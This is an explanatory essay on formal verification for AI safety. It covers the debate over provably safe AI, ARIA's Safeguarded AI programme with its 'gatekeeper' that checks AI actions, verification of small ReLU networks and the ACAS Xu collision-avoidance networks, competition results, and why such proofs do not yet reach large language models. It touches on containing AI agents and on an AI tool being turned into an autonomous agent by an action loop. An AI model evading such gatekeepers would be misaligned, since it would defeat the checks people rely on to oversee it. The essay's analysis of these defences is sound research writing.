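Dickson's central objection is that proofs are about symbols, and nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for physical events. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. They had proved nothing about the landing itself, which a short circuit could still have ruined. No maker of self-driving cars has a proof that its cars never crash, though these companies have spent heavily on safety and would profit enormously from one.

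Omohundro replied that physicists do have complete laws for everyday conditions and that engineers have built reliable models on top of them. The world has about five million bridges, and collapses are rare enough to make the news. He suggested writing the design rules for bridges in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check, so that anyone could confirm that a design followed them. He added that proving something about a system does not always require simulating it. For example, a mass bouncing on an ideal spring keeps the same total energy. If the spring's stiffness is 200 newtons per metre and the energy is 1 joule, the mass can never move more than 10 centimetres from its resting point, however long it bounces.

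The spring example shows that not every proof needs a full simulation, but nobody knows a comparable law for what people do with a chatbot's answers. The bridge example supports Omohundro less well. Another participant observed that the design rules work because designers want their bridges to stand up, and that someone who wanted a collapse could follow every rule and still build in a fault. Omohundro accepted that today's engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. Dickson's argument is therefore stronger here, since Omohundro and Tegmark want proofs mainly as a defence against such adversaries.

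Biology is the hardest case to model. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require predicting what it does in a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds says such a prediction would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" and that about 40 per cent of human RNA is unknown.

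Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark need something much simpler. Committees already decide what high-security laboratories may make. A synthesiser could accept only sequences that carry such a committee's digital signature, and could erase its own secret keys if anyone tampered with it. This reply is strong because it replaces "the machine makes nothing harmful", which nobody can define, with "the machine makes nothing unsigned", which is a property of the machine. But the committee still has to judge harm without a proof, and the 2023 paper had also called for proofs that biochemical designs are safe for humans, so the critics were responding to something it had proposed. Requiring signatures also does little for chatbots, because a committee cannot approve every possible answer to every possible prompt the way it can approve a list of sequences.

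### Missing data and unreliable parts

Even a perfect model requires data on the initial state of the world. Dickson cites a project in which Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

Part of Omohundro's answer came in an exchange about the container ship that lost power and brought down a bridge in Baltimore in 2024. He imagined ships with a trustworthy digital record of how each component was made and maintained. Someone asked how detailed the model of the ship's power supply should be, since power sources on a circuit diagram never fail and calculating from basic physics is impossible. Omohundro conceded that nobody can prevent physical failures in general, and said the aim was to limit their probability and the damage they do.

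Better records would make those limits more accurate. But a failure rate for generators comes from experience with generators, so any proof that uses it depends on an estimate. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows for this, as one of its defenders reminded Dickson. Dickson replied that probabilities are of little use against an attacker who needs to succeed only once. If a synthesiser had a 1 per cent chance of making a forbidden pathogen at each attempt, and the attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 63 per cent. Dickson is right about such cases, but a well-founded limit on the failure rate would be worth having for ships, where nobody is repeatedly trying to cause a blackout.

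Dickson also asks how users can know that a proof is about the system they are using. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet might receive a valid proof about a different model. Omohundro emphasises that anyone can check a proof without trusting the seller, but this check only establishes that the proof is valid. Linking the proof to a particular machine would require the tamper-proof hardware that he and Tegmark propose. Ammann still listed this among the open problems in 2026.

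### Would anyone use it?

Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but doubts that such software can replace generally capable AI. Explicit programs will not outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so developers who used only such programs would fall behind. He also thinks that an AI restricted to being a tool will not stay one, because a user can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the reply automatically.

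Omohundro's scheme avoids part of this problem. It lets developers make the AI as powerful as they like and accepts its output only with a proof, so nobody has to give up machine learning. The loop is also harmless if every action must pass the check and the check covers the right property. But someone has to install these checks in power grids, telephone networks and laboratories, while competitors save money by doing without them. Omohundro himself expected this to happen only after large AI-powered attacks, so he and his critics disagree less about competitiveness than it seems.

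### What has Safeguarded AI delivered?

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million. Its original director was David Dalrymple, who was first author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The first plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

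The programme has since cancelled an £18 million project to train specialised AI for the work and put the money into software tools for writing models and checking proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought many of the necessary skills would soon arrive without ARIA's help. This progress supports Omohundro's confidence that AI would get better at proving things, but Dickson had largely granted that. He doubted only that AI would soon help as much with models and specifications.

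ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, progress had disproved the programme's assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who has taken over from Dalrymple, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. Both developments are what one would expect from Hatfield-Dodds's argument about competition.

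By late 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page invites further teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs of its key properties, and a separate team will attack each finished system. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice puts the funding at £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. The team on one of the earlier projects interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply, built mathematical models of how it works, and is now testing uses with industrial partners.

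The general toolkit is still being built, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. The new projects concern properties of programs, so they are much closer to the A340 proof than to the weapon requirement. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine especially carefully. Part of the programme therefore deals with how the people a system affects could agree on which risks to accept.

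## Proving properties of small neural networks

Some neural networks have requirements that an engineer can write down exactly, such as a limit on one of the output numbers. Tools can prove some of these requirements with the same ideas that worked on flight software, and a network with two neurons is enough to show how. Its input is a number x between −1 and 1, and its output is

```
y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x)
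```

ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A neuron that computes ReLU(z) is on if z is positive and off otherwise. If x is 0.7, ReLU(x) is 0.7 and ReLU(−x) is 0, so y is 0.7. If x is −0.7, y is again 0.7. y is always the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1.

Suppose the specification requires y to be at most 1.5. A reader can see that this holds, but a verifier needs a method that also works on networks too large to check by eye.

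### Intervals, splits and lines

Plain interval analysis fails here. Since x lies in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie in [0, 1]. The analysis therefore gives [0, 2] for their sum, which doesn't rule out a value of 1.7. The intervals don't record that the two neurons are never both on, just as they didn't record that both r's in `r - r` were the same number.

One remedy is to split the problem by the sign of x. If x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most 1 and ReLU(−x) is 0, so y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1, so y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every x from −1 to 1, so they prove the property.

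The other remedy is to replace the intervals with straight lines. ReLU(x) is 0 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 1. The line through these two points is (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(x) never rises above it. For the same reason, ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

This proves the property without a split. The x's cancel because each line keeps track of how its neuron depends on x.

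*Bound propagation* carries lines like these through a network, layer by layer, until the output lies between two linear functions of the input. If a neuron's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line can be αz for any slope α from 0 to 1, and the choice affects how much can be proved. Suppose the goal is to show that y is never negative. With slope 1 for ReLU(x) and slope 0 for ReLU(−x), a tool proves only that y ≥ x, and therefore that y ≥ −1. With equal slopes, the x terms cancel and the tool proves that y ≥ 0. Good tools search for the best slopes automatically. If z cannot change sign, the neuron is always on or always off, and no approximation is necessary.

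Lines are not always enough. Adding two more neurons to the example gives a new output:

```
w = y - 2*ReLU(x - 0.5) - 2*ReLU(-x - 0.5)
```

The largest value of w is 0.5, which it reaches at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. But lines of this kind can prove only that w is at most 1, so they cannot prove a limit of 0.6.

A split on the sign of x solves this. If x is at least 0, ReLU(x) is simply x, and the neurons ReLU(−x) and ReLU(−x − 0.5) are off. Only ReLU(x − 0.5) can still be on or off. Its lower line with slope 1/2 is (x − 0.5)/2, so

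w ≤ x − 2 × (x − 0.5)/2 = 0.5

The case of negative x is a mirror image, which completes the proof.

*Branch and bound* automates this combination. The tool computes bounds for the whole problem, and if they don't prove the property, it splits the problem in two and computes tighter bounds for each part. It can split on the range of an input or on whether a neuron is on or off. It drops a part once the bounds prove the property there and keeps splitting the others. Tools usually also search directly for an input that violates the property, because a single one disproves it.

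In exact arithmetic, this method is sound because the bounds always cover every possible value. Given enough time, it is also complete for ReLU networks, because once the tool has fixed the state of every neuron, the network is a linear function, which is easy to check exactly.

### Why no method is fast on every network

The four neurons in the last example have 16 combinations of on and off, but the proof needed only two cases because a single split settled three neurons at once. Larger networks can't always be reduced to so few cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that deciding whether some input violates a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every network would therefore yield fast methods for thousands of other problems, such as planning timetables and delivery routes. Nobody has found a fast method for any of these problems in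 decades of trying.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU is enough to evaluate a clause:

```
1 - ReLU(1 - (a + b + (1 - c)))
```

If at least one of the three parts is true, the sum in the inner brackets is 1 or more, the ReLU gives 0, and the result is 1. If all three are false, the sum is 0 and so is the result. The network evaluates each clause this way and adds up the results. For a puzzle with 50 clauses, the total reaches 50 only if the input solves the puzzle. A verifier that can decide whether the total always stays below 50 can therefore solve the puzzle.

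The proof still has a gap, because a network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1. If every variable is 1/2, the three parts of any clause add up to 1.5 and the clause counts as true, so every puzzle would seem to have a solution. To prevent this, the network can also compute x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x, and the property can require the result to be 0. For inputs from 0 to 1, that happens only if x is exactly 0 or 1. The formula that Katz and colleagues print for this step doesn't work, because it also allows 1/2, but this replacement repairs the proof.

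NP-completeness concerns the worst case. The networks that Katz and colleagues wanted to verify had 300 neurons each, which allows up to 2^300 combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10^90, too many for any computer to go through. But these networks were trained for a practical task, not built to encode hard puzzles.

### The collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system under development that issues turn advisories to unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 small neural networks that need less than three megabytes in total.

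Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

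Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The third concerns an intruder straight ahead. It applies if:

- the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away;
- its direction is within 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees, of straight ahead;
- its heading differs from the aircraft's own by at least 3.10 radians, which is almost exactly head-on;
- the aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

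In all such cases, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. This specification is complete and uses only the network's numerical inputs and outputs.

Reluplex, the tool that Katz and colleagues built, relies on simplex, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. Simplex cannot handle a neuron that may be on or off. Reluplex therefore lets a neuron's output temporarily be inconsistent with its input, repairs these mismatches one at a time, and considers a neuron's on and off cases separately only after five repairs. On eight easy test questions, with a limit of four hours per question, the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, each in at most 93 seconds.

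Reluplex proved the property about the intruder straight ahead for all 42 networks to which it applies. The proofs took just under eight hours in total, or about 11 minutes per network, and required about 1,240 splits per network instead of 2^300. Katz and colleagues found that after splits on about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds often settled the rest.

Other properties took much longer. One limits the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex needed about 110 hours to prove it for 41 networks and did not finish on the remaining four. Reluplex also did not finish checking whether one network never outputs a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, a property that covers almost the entire input range of that network.

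Two of the ten properties were false for some networks. In one case, Reluplex found an input for which the network's output differed from the original table, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it. The other property said that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option when the intruder is far away and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks because they are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable, so the requirement was wrong.

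The same properties are now a standard test for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition in which each tool gets 116 seconds for each combination of a property and a network, and scores nothing if it runs out of time. In 2017, some of these combinations took days to check.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

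The proof about the intruder straight ahead has limited practical value, because if the two aircraft are at the same altitude, even the right advisory comes too late to help. They approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover the 1,800 feet between them in less than a second, and a strong turn changes the heading by only 3 degrees per second.

The other nine properties have the same limitation, because each describes what a network outputs at a single moment. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) therefore analysed the networks and the aircraft's motion together over complete encounters.

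They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight ahead at a constant speed. These assumptions favoured the system. A system that fails under them cannot be safe in general, because some real intruders fly straight ahead.

Bak and Tran worked backwards from near collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. For each group of near collisions, they computed every situation one second earlier that could have led to it. They ran the networks on these situations, kept those where the networks output the necessary advisory, and went back another second. If no situations are left, that group of near collisions cannot happen. If the chain goes back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles), where the system is not yet active, an ordinary encounter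 can end in a near collision.

Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, which kept the number of situations finite. The method then only has to run the networks, not analyze their neurons, so it works for a network of any size or design as long as it has few inputs. A near collision in the rounded system might not happen in the original, so Bak and Tran made the rounding finer until they found encounters in which the original networks also failed.

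The verdict applies only to an early prototype. Bak and Tran also proved that the rounded version is safe if the aircraft's own speed stays within stricter limits, though their analysis checked for collisions only once per second.

Proofs about complete systems still concern small networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 such problems. In one, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's speed, and the task is to prove that the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes. The proof covers only starting speeds within a range of 0.2 units. Another problem concerns a system related to ACAS Xu that uses nine networks, each with 100 hidden neurons, to issue advisories to climb or descend.

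### Local robustness

There is no definition of a pedestrian in pixels to check an image classifier against, so researchers often prove a property that doesn't need one. A network is *locally robust* at an input x, within a distance δ, if it gives the same label to x and to every input x′ whose values each differ from the corresponding values in x by at most δ. For a photograph, this means that changing the brightness of any of the pixels by at most δ doesn't change the label.

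Katz and colleagues tested this for five inputs to one of the collision-avoidance networks. At one input, Reluplex proved that the advisory stays the same within a distance of 0.025, but found a change within 0.05. At another, proving that the advisory stays the same took about four hours for a distance of 0.1 and six seconds for 0.01. A larger neighbourhood leaves more neurons undecided, so the tool has to split more often.

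Local robustness is a weak property. A network that labels every photograph "pedestrian" is robust, and so is one that mislabels a photograph and all its neighbours in the same way. A proof also covers only one photograph and its neighbours. Katz and colleagues also defined a global version, which requires any two similar inputs to have similar scores. To prove it, the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network at once over the full range of inputs, and they managed this only for small networks.

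### What the best tools can do

The competition gives a fairly good picture of current tools. An *instance* consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for an undecided instance, and loses 150 points for an incorrect result. The organisers group related instances into benchmarks and rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. They run all tools on rented machines of equal cost.

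*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools that completed the 2025 round. Thirteen tools took part in 2026. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won in both years. It combines bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors.

The main part of the 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400. Ladner and colleagues give these results for its 3,373 instances:

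| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
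| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The winner settled about 94 per cent of the instances. This rate is not the chance of success on a new network, because the contestants voted on which benchmarks to include, and some benchmark creators had removed instances that were too easy.

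The results for SuperSimple show how much branching helps. This deliberately basic baseline searches for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation, and gives up without branching if neither works. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only about a quarter as many proofs. Finding a violation is often easy if one exists, and most of the extra effort in the better tools goes into proving that none exists.

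### Does a proof about 138 million parameters mean that size is solved?

The networks in the competition have from about a hundred to 138 million parameters, and between 1 and about 1.2 million inputs that can vary. The largest, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has about 10,000 times as many parameters as a collision-avoidance network, which might suggest that verifiers have nearly caught up with modern AI.

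However, the benchmark has only 18 instances, and each concerns small changes to a single image. In the easiest ones, only one of the 150,528 input values can change. The inputs of most neurons then barely change, so these neurons stay on or stay off, and the network behaves almost like a linear function in that tiny region, however many parameters it has. The bounds are enough to show that these neurons are fixed, so the verifier doesn't need to split them into cases. In the hardest instances, all the input values can change, and the bounds may leave far more neurons undecided.

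The number of undecided neurons therefore matters more than the number of parameters. Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, shows this by rewriting a network to have more neurons that can switch on or off while computing exactly the same outputs. The property still holds, but it is harder to prove.

The best tool, α,β-CROWN, can still fail on much smaller networks. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, contributed six image classifiers that he had trained to be robust and easy to verify. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, and a label counts as robust if it stays the same when no pixel changes by more than 2 steps on a scale of 255. Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. It ran out of time on about 5 per cent of all the images, and on 14 per cent for the worst network. That network labels 85 per cent of its test images correctly, but the tool could prove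 that the label is both correct and robust for only 60 per cent.

### When the verifier is wrong

The incorrect results in the table's last column would worry an aviation authority, since the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C requires a sound analysis. But an incorrect result can be either a false proof or an invalid counterexample, which is much less dangerous. Agate's developer attributes its incorrect results to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

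False proofs are also harder to catch. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but for most instances nobody knows the right answer in advance. They can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Otherwise, the false proof earns 10 points.

A low error count does not show that a verification tool is sound. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and reports a property as proved if the extremes it finds satisfy the property. Its developer calls such results unsound. The tool reported 204 proofs, yet the organisers counted only two incorrect results of any kind.

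Two benchmarks test verifiers more directly. The first converts 100 logic puzzles into ReLU networks using the construction from the NP-completeness proof. Half of the puzzles are known to be solvable and half unsolvable. The second, SoundnessBench, contains deliberately planted counterexamples that the usual search methods are unlikely to find.

Rounding is another source of error. Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers because exact fractions would be too slow. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error, but they state that this does not guarantee soundness. Their results about the collision-avoidance networks were therefore not proofs in the strict sense that DO-178C's supplement requires. PyRAT, which applies abstract interpretation to networks much as Astrée applies it to C, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

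A verifier is a program and can have bugs. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University produced Vibecheck in two months by having an AI model, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, write the code. It came second with no recorded errors, but this is only test evidence, and nobody has proved that Vibecheck is sound. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want every tool to output a proof that another program can check, so that users would no longer have to trust the verifier.

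## Why the proofs do not reach large language models

The best verifiers in the competition handle networks built from weighted sums and ReLUs. Large language models are transformers, which also multiply uncertain numbers together, exponentiate them and divide by them. A verifier can bound each of these operations, but the bounds are often loose, and the error accumulates across layers. Text is also a harder input than a photograph, because a small change to a sentence can reverse its meaning.

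### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer represents each token by a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each token in the vocabulary starts with its own fixed vector, and each layer adjusts the vectors to account for the surrounding text. In "the spoilers opened because they were armed", a mechanism called attention adds information from "spoilers" to the vector for "they".

From each token's vector, the layer computes three more vectors by weighted sums: a query, a key and a value. To update "they", it multiplies the numbers in that token's query by the matching numbers in another token's key and adds up the products, which gives the other token a score. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With q for the query and k and v for the keys and values, the layer computes this weighted average:

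(e^(q·k1) × v1 + … + e^(q·kn) × vn) / (e^(q·k1) + … + e^(q·kn))

It adds the result to the vector for "they". A small ordinary network then processes each position separately, and normalisation steps keep the numbers in a similar range.

The products cause the first difficulty. Suppose the query and the key are single numbers that both depend on an input x between −1 and 1, with q = 1 + x and k = 1 − x. Their product is 1 − x², which lies between 0 and 1. An interval analyser tracks only the ranges of q and k, which are both [0, 2], so it computes a range of [0, 4] for the product. As with `r - r`, it ignores the dependence between the two values. Bound propagation handled sums well because the x's cancelled, but multiplying two lines gives a curve, which the tool has to enclose between new lines. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu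 and colleagues, 2023) left tight convex bounds for such products to future work.

Softmax magnifies the error because it exponentiates the scores. Since e^1 is about 2.7 and e^4 about 55, a score of 4 instead of 1 makes a token count for about 20 times as much before softmax divides by the sum. The layer then multiplies the weights by the values, which are uncertain too.

Normalisation adds a division. The usual kind subtracts a vector's average from each of its numbers, then divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. If a number lies in [−1, 1] after the subtraction and the standard deviation lies in [0.1, 2], interval analysis gives a range of −10 to 10 for the result. The standard deviation can be small only when the numbers are close together, but the intervals don't capture that relationship.

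Each layer also starts from the previous layer's overestimate. If every layer made the intervals three times too wide, they would be nine times too wide after two layers and about 5 × 10^47 times too wide after a hundred. The real factor varies with the network and the input.

Even a single layer can make a bound useless. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) applied standard bound propagation to a small attention network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. The network's label stays the same as long as a number called the margin is above zero. When each pixel could change by 2 per cent of the brightness range, the average proven lower limit on the margin was 1.9. At 3 per cent it was −8.3, and at 5 per cent −74.5. The paper's own method proved a limit of −2.1 at 5 per cent, so at least 72 of the 74.5 points below zero came from loose bounds rather than from the network.

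### A softmax bound in numbers

Suppose one attention step involves three tokens with the values −3, 2 and 5, and a verifier has to prove that their weighted average is positive, given that each score lies between 0 and 0.69. Softmax turns each score into a number between e^0 = 1 and e^0.69 ≈ 2, then divides it by the sum of the three results.

The simplest approach bounds each weight separately. A token's weight is largest when its own number is 2 and the others are 1, which gives 2/4 = 0.5. It is smallest when its own number is 1 and the others are 2, which gives 1/5 = 0.2. The worst case then combines the largest weight for −3 with the smallest weights for 2 and 5:

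0.5 × (−3) + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = −0.1

This is negative, so the proof fails. But these weights add up to 0.9, and real softmax weights always add up to 1. A verifier that knows this has to assign the missing 0.1 to one of the other two tokens. The lowest result comes from giving it to the token with value 2:

0.5 × (−3) + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 0.1

Now the proof succeeds. The bound is still slightly pessimistic, because the first weight can be 0.5 only if the other two are both 0.25.

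Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's method finds the exact minimum. Increasing one token's number always pulls the average towards that token's value, so the minimum occurs where every number is at one end of its range. That leaves eight combinations. They prove that it is enough to sort the tokens by value, give the high number to the first few and the low number to the rest, and try every cut-off point:

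| Tokens with the high number | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−3 + 2 + 5) / 3 | 1.33 |
| −3 | (−6 + 2 + 5) / 4 | 0.25 |
| −3 and 2 | (−6 + 4 + 5) / 5 | 0.60 |
| All three | (−6 + 4 + 10) / 6 | 1.33 |

The exact minimum is 0.25. For 128 tokens, the method needs 129 candidates instead of 2^128.

They also prove that no sound method can get a better limit from the score ranges alone. To improve on it, a verifier needs more information, for example that two of the scores can never both be high. It also needs good bounds on the values, which this example treated as known. In one set of tiny test cases, loose value bounds caused about three quarters of the gap that remained once the softmax step was exact.

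### From film reviews to small images

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, built the first verifier for transformers. It encloses every operation between linear bounds, which were much tighter than plain intervals. They used it to test whether networks that classify a text's sentiment as positive or negative were locally robust to small changes in the word vectors.

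DeepT (2021) used abstract interpretation for the same task. According to *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), DeepT gained precision partly from a constraint on the sum of the softmax weights, like the one that made the proof succeed in the example. Liao and colleagues knew of no other work on verifying transformers at the time. They tried to find the exact size of the smallest change that alters a label, but their method applies to networks that replace softmax with a simpler function called sparsemax.

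Wei and colleagues tightened the softmax bounds further and tested them on three attention networks for handwritten digits and on a film-review classifier. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) looks for the largest distance from an input within which the label provably stays the same. It covers only encoders, which are suited to classifying text, and not the models behind chatbots, which generate text.

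For pixel changes of 3 per cent, Vertex-Softmax raised the share of correctly classified images with a provably unchanged label from 20 to 78 per cent on a network that tells 0s from 1s. The network takes each image as 16 patches, which serve as tokens. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 per cent. These networks have a single attention block and no layer normalisation.

The 2025 verification competition included a benchmark of two vision transformers, which Kaulen and colleagues describe. The α,β-CROWN team deliberately made them shallow and narrow, with two and three layers and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The team also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which uses fixed numbers after training and so avoids dividing by an uncertain one. The networks classify 32-by-32-pixel images with about 60 per cent accuracy.

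The task was to prove that an image's label stays the same when no pixel changes by more than 1 step on a scale of 255. Given 100 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved this for 125 of 200 images, PyRAT for 83 and NeuralSAT for 67. No tool found a counterexample for any of the rest, so α,β-CROWN left 75 images undecided. The 200 images excluded those that a basic verifier could easily verify and those for which a search had found a counterexample, so the success rate on ordinary images would differ.

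### How much does size matter?

Llama 3.1 405B has more than five million times as many parameters as the larger of these vision transformers, but parameter count predicts the difficulty of verification as poorly here as it did for VGGNet-16.

Another benchmark in the same competition has networks with up to 68 million parameters, about 900 times as many as the small vision transformers. Each network generates a picture of a car at a given distance and then estimates the distance from the picture. Some of these networks also contain vision transformers. Three tools settled all 21 instances. The networks have only five inputs, each varying within a small range, while the small vision transformers have 3,072.

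Some properties are easy to prove for models of any size. A language model uses softmax at the end to produce token probabilities, so they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 regardless of how many parameters the model has or what their values are.

A property is harder to prove when it involves more of the network's behaviour, when more inputs can vary, and when the bounds become looser between the input and the output. For the properties people care about, large language models are difficult in all three respects. They have many layers, and the number of attention scores grows roughly with the square of the text's length. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, each attention head compares about 50 million pairs of positions.

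A chatbot also runs its network again for every token it writes, whereas the vision transformers in the benchmark produce a single label. If the bounds don't determine which of two tokens scores higher, the verifier has to follow both continuations. With two possibilities at each of 100 steps, there are 2^100 texts to follow.

### When are two prompts close?

Limiting how far each pixel in a photograph can change gives a sensible set of similar images. Researchers often apply this idea to text by letting word vectors move a small distance, but the resulting set is harder to interpret.

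Almost all the points near a word's vector do not correspond to any word. A proof that covers them is stronger than necessary, and a counterexample among them may be an input that no user can type. The real words nearby may have very different meanings. "Good" and "bad" tend to appear in similar sentences, so training can place their vectors close together. Replacing one with the other should change the label of a film review, so a correct classifier has to fail the test if the allowed distance covers both. A paraphrase that uses different words in a different order may lie far outside the allowed distance.

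*ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* argues that a certified distance removes the worry about synonym attacks within that distance. That is true, but it doesn't cover synonyms whose vectors are farther away. If the list of synonyms is short, a tester doesn't need the distance. Three replaceable words with five options each give 125 versions of a sentence, and running the classifier on all 125 proves the property for that list, barring computer faults.

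The safeNLP benchmark, also in the competition, tries to define similarity through sentences instead. One of its two datasets concerns users who ask whether they are talking to a robot, because EU law requires chatbots to tell them. The other concerns medical questions. The benchmark's creators generated variants of each relevant sentence with the same meaning, by changing characters and words and by asking a language model for paraphrases. A second language model turned every variant into a vector. The creators then drew the smallest box around these vectors in a 30-dimensional space. The verifiers' task is to prove that a classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

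α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances within 20 seconds each. It proved 433 and found counterexamples for the other 647. But the classifier has only about 4,000 parameters, and the language model that turns sentences into vectors is outside the proof. A new paraphrase might land outside the box. A sentence with a different meaning might land inside, and the proof would then guarantee that the classifier gets it wrong. The benchmark makes good use of current verifiers on a realistic question, but it verifies the last small step of a system whose first step is a language model.

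### Trying every prompt

A developer could try to prove that a property holds for every prompt up to some length, without defining a distance between prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^10 = 10^50 prompts of ten tokens. A computer that tested a billion of them a second would need about 3 × 10^33 years. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but the developer can't simply leave them out, because an attacker could type them.

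*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) states a lower bound for verifiers that can only send prompts to a model and read the answers. In the worst case, the number of prompts such a verifier needs grows in proportion to the number of possible prompts. The paper gives no proof, but the reason is simple. Suppose a verifier declares a model safe after trying all but one of the prompts. A second model could give the same answers to those prompts and a dangerous answer to the remaining one. The verifier would have the same evidence for both models, so it would wrongly declare the second one safe too. A sound verifier must therefore try every prompt before declaring a model safe.

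As with Dijkstra's multiplier, the solution is to examine the system's internals. The bound applies to a customer who uses a chatbot over the internet, but not to a developer who has the weights. Agarwal and colleagues want verifiers to work with sets of prompts that have a compact description, such as all prompts that match a pattern. Their own method approximates a transformer by a simpler machine called an automaton. It still requires computation that grows exponentially with the length of the text, and they have not run it on a real transformer.

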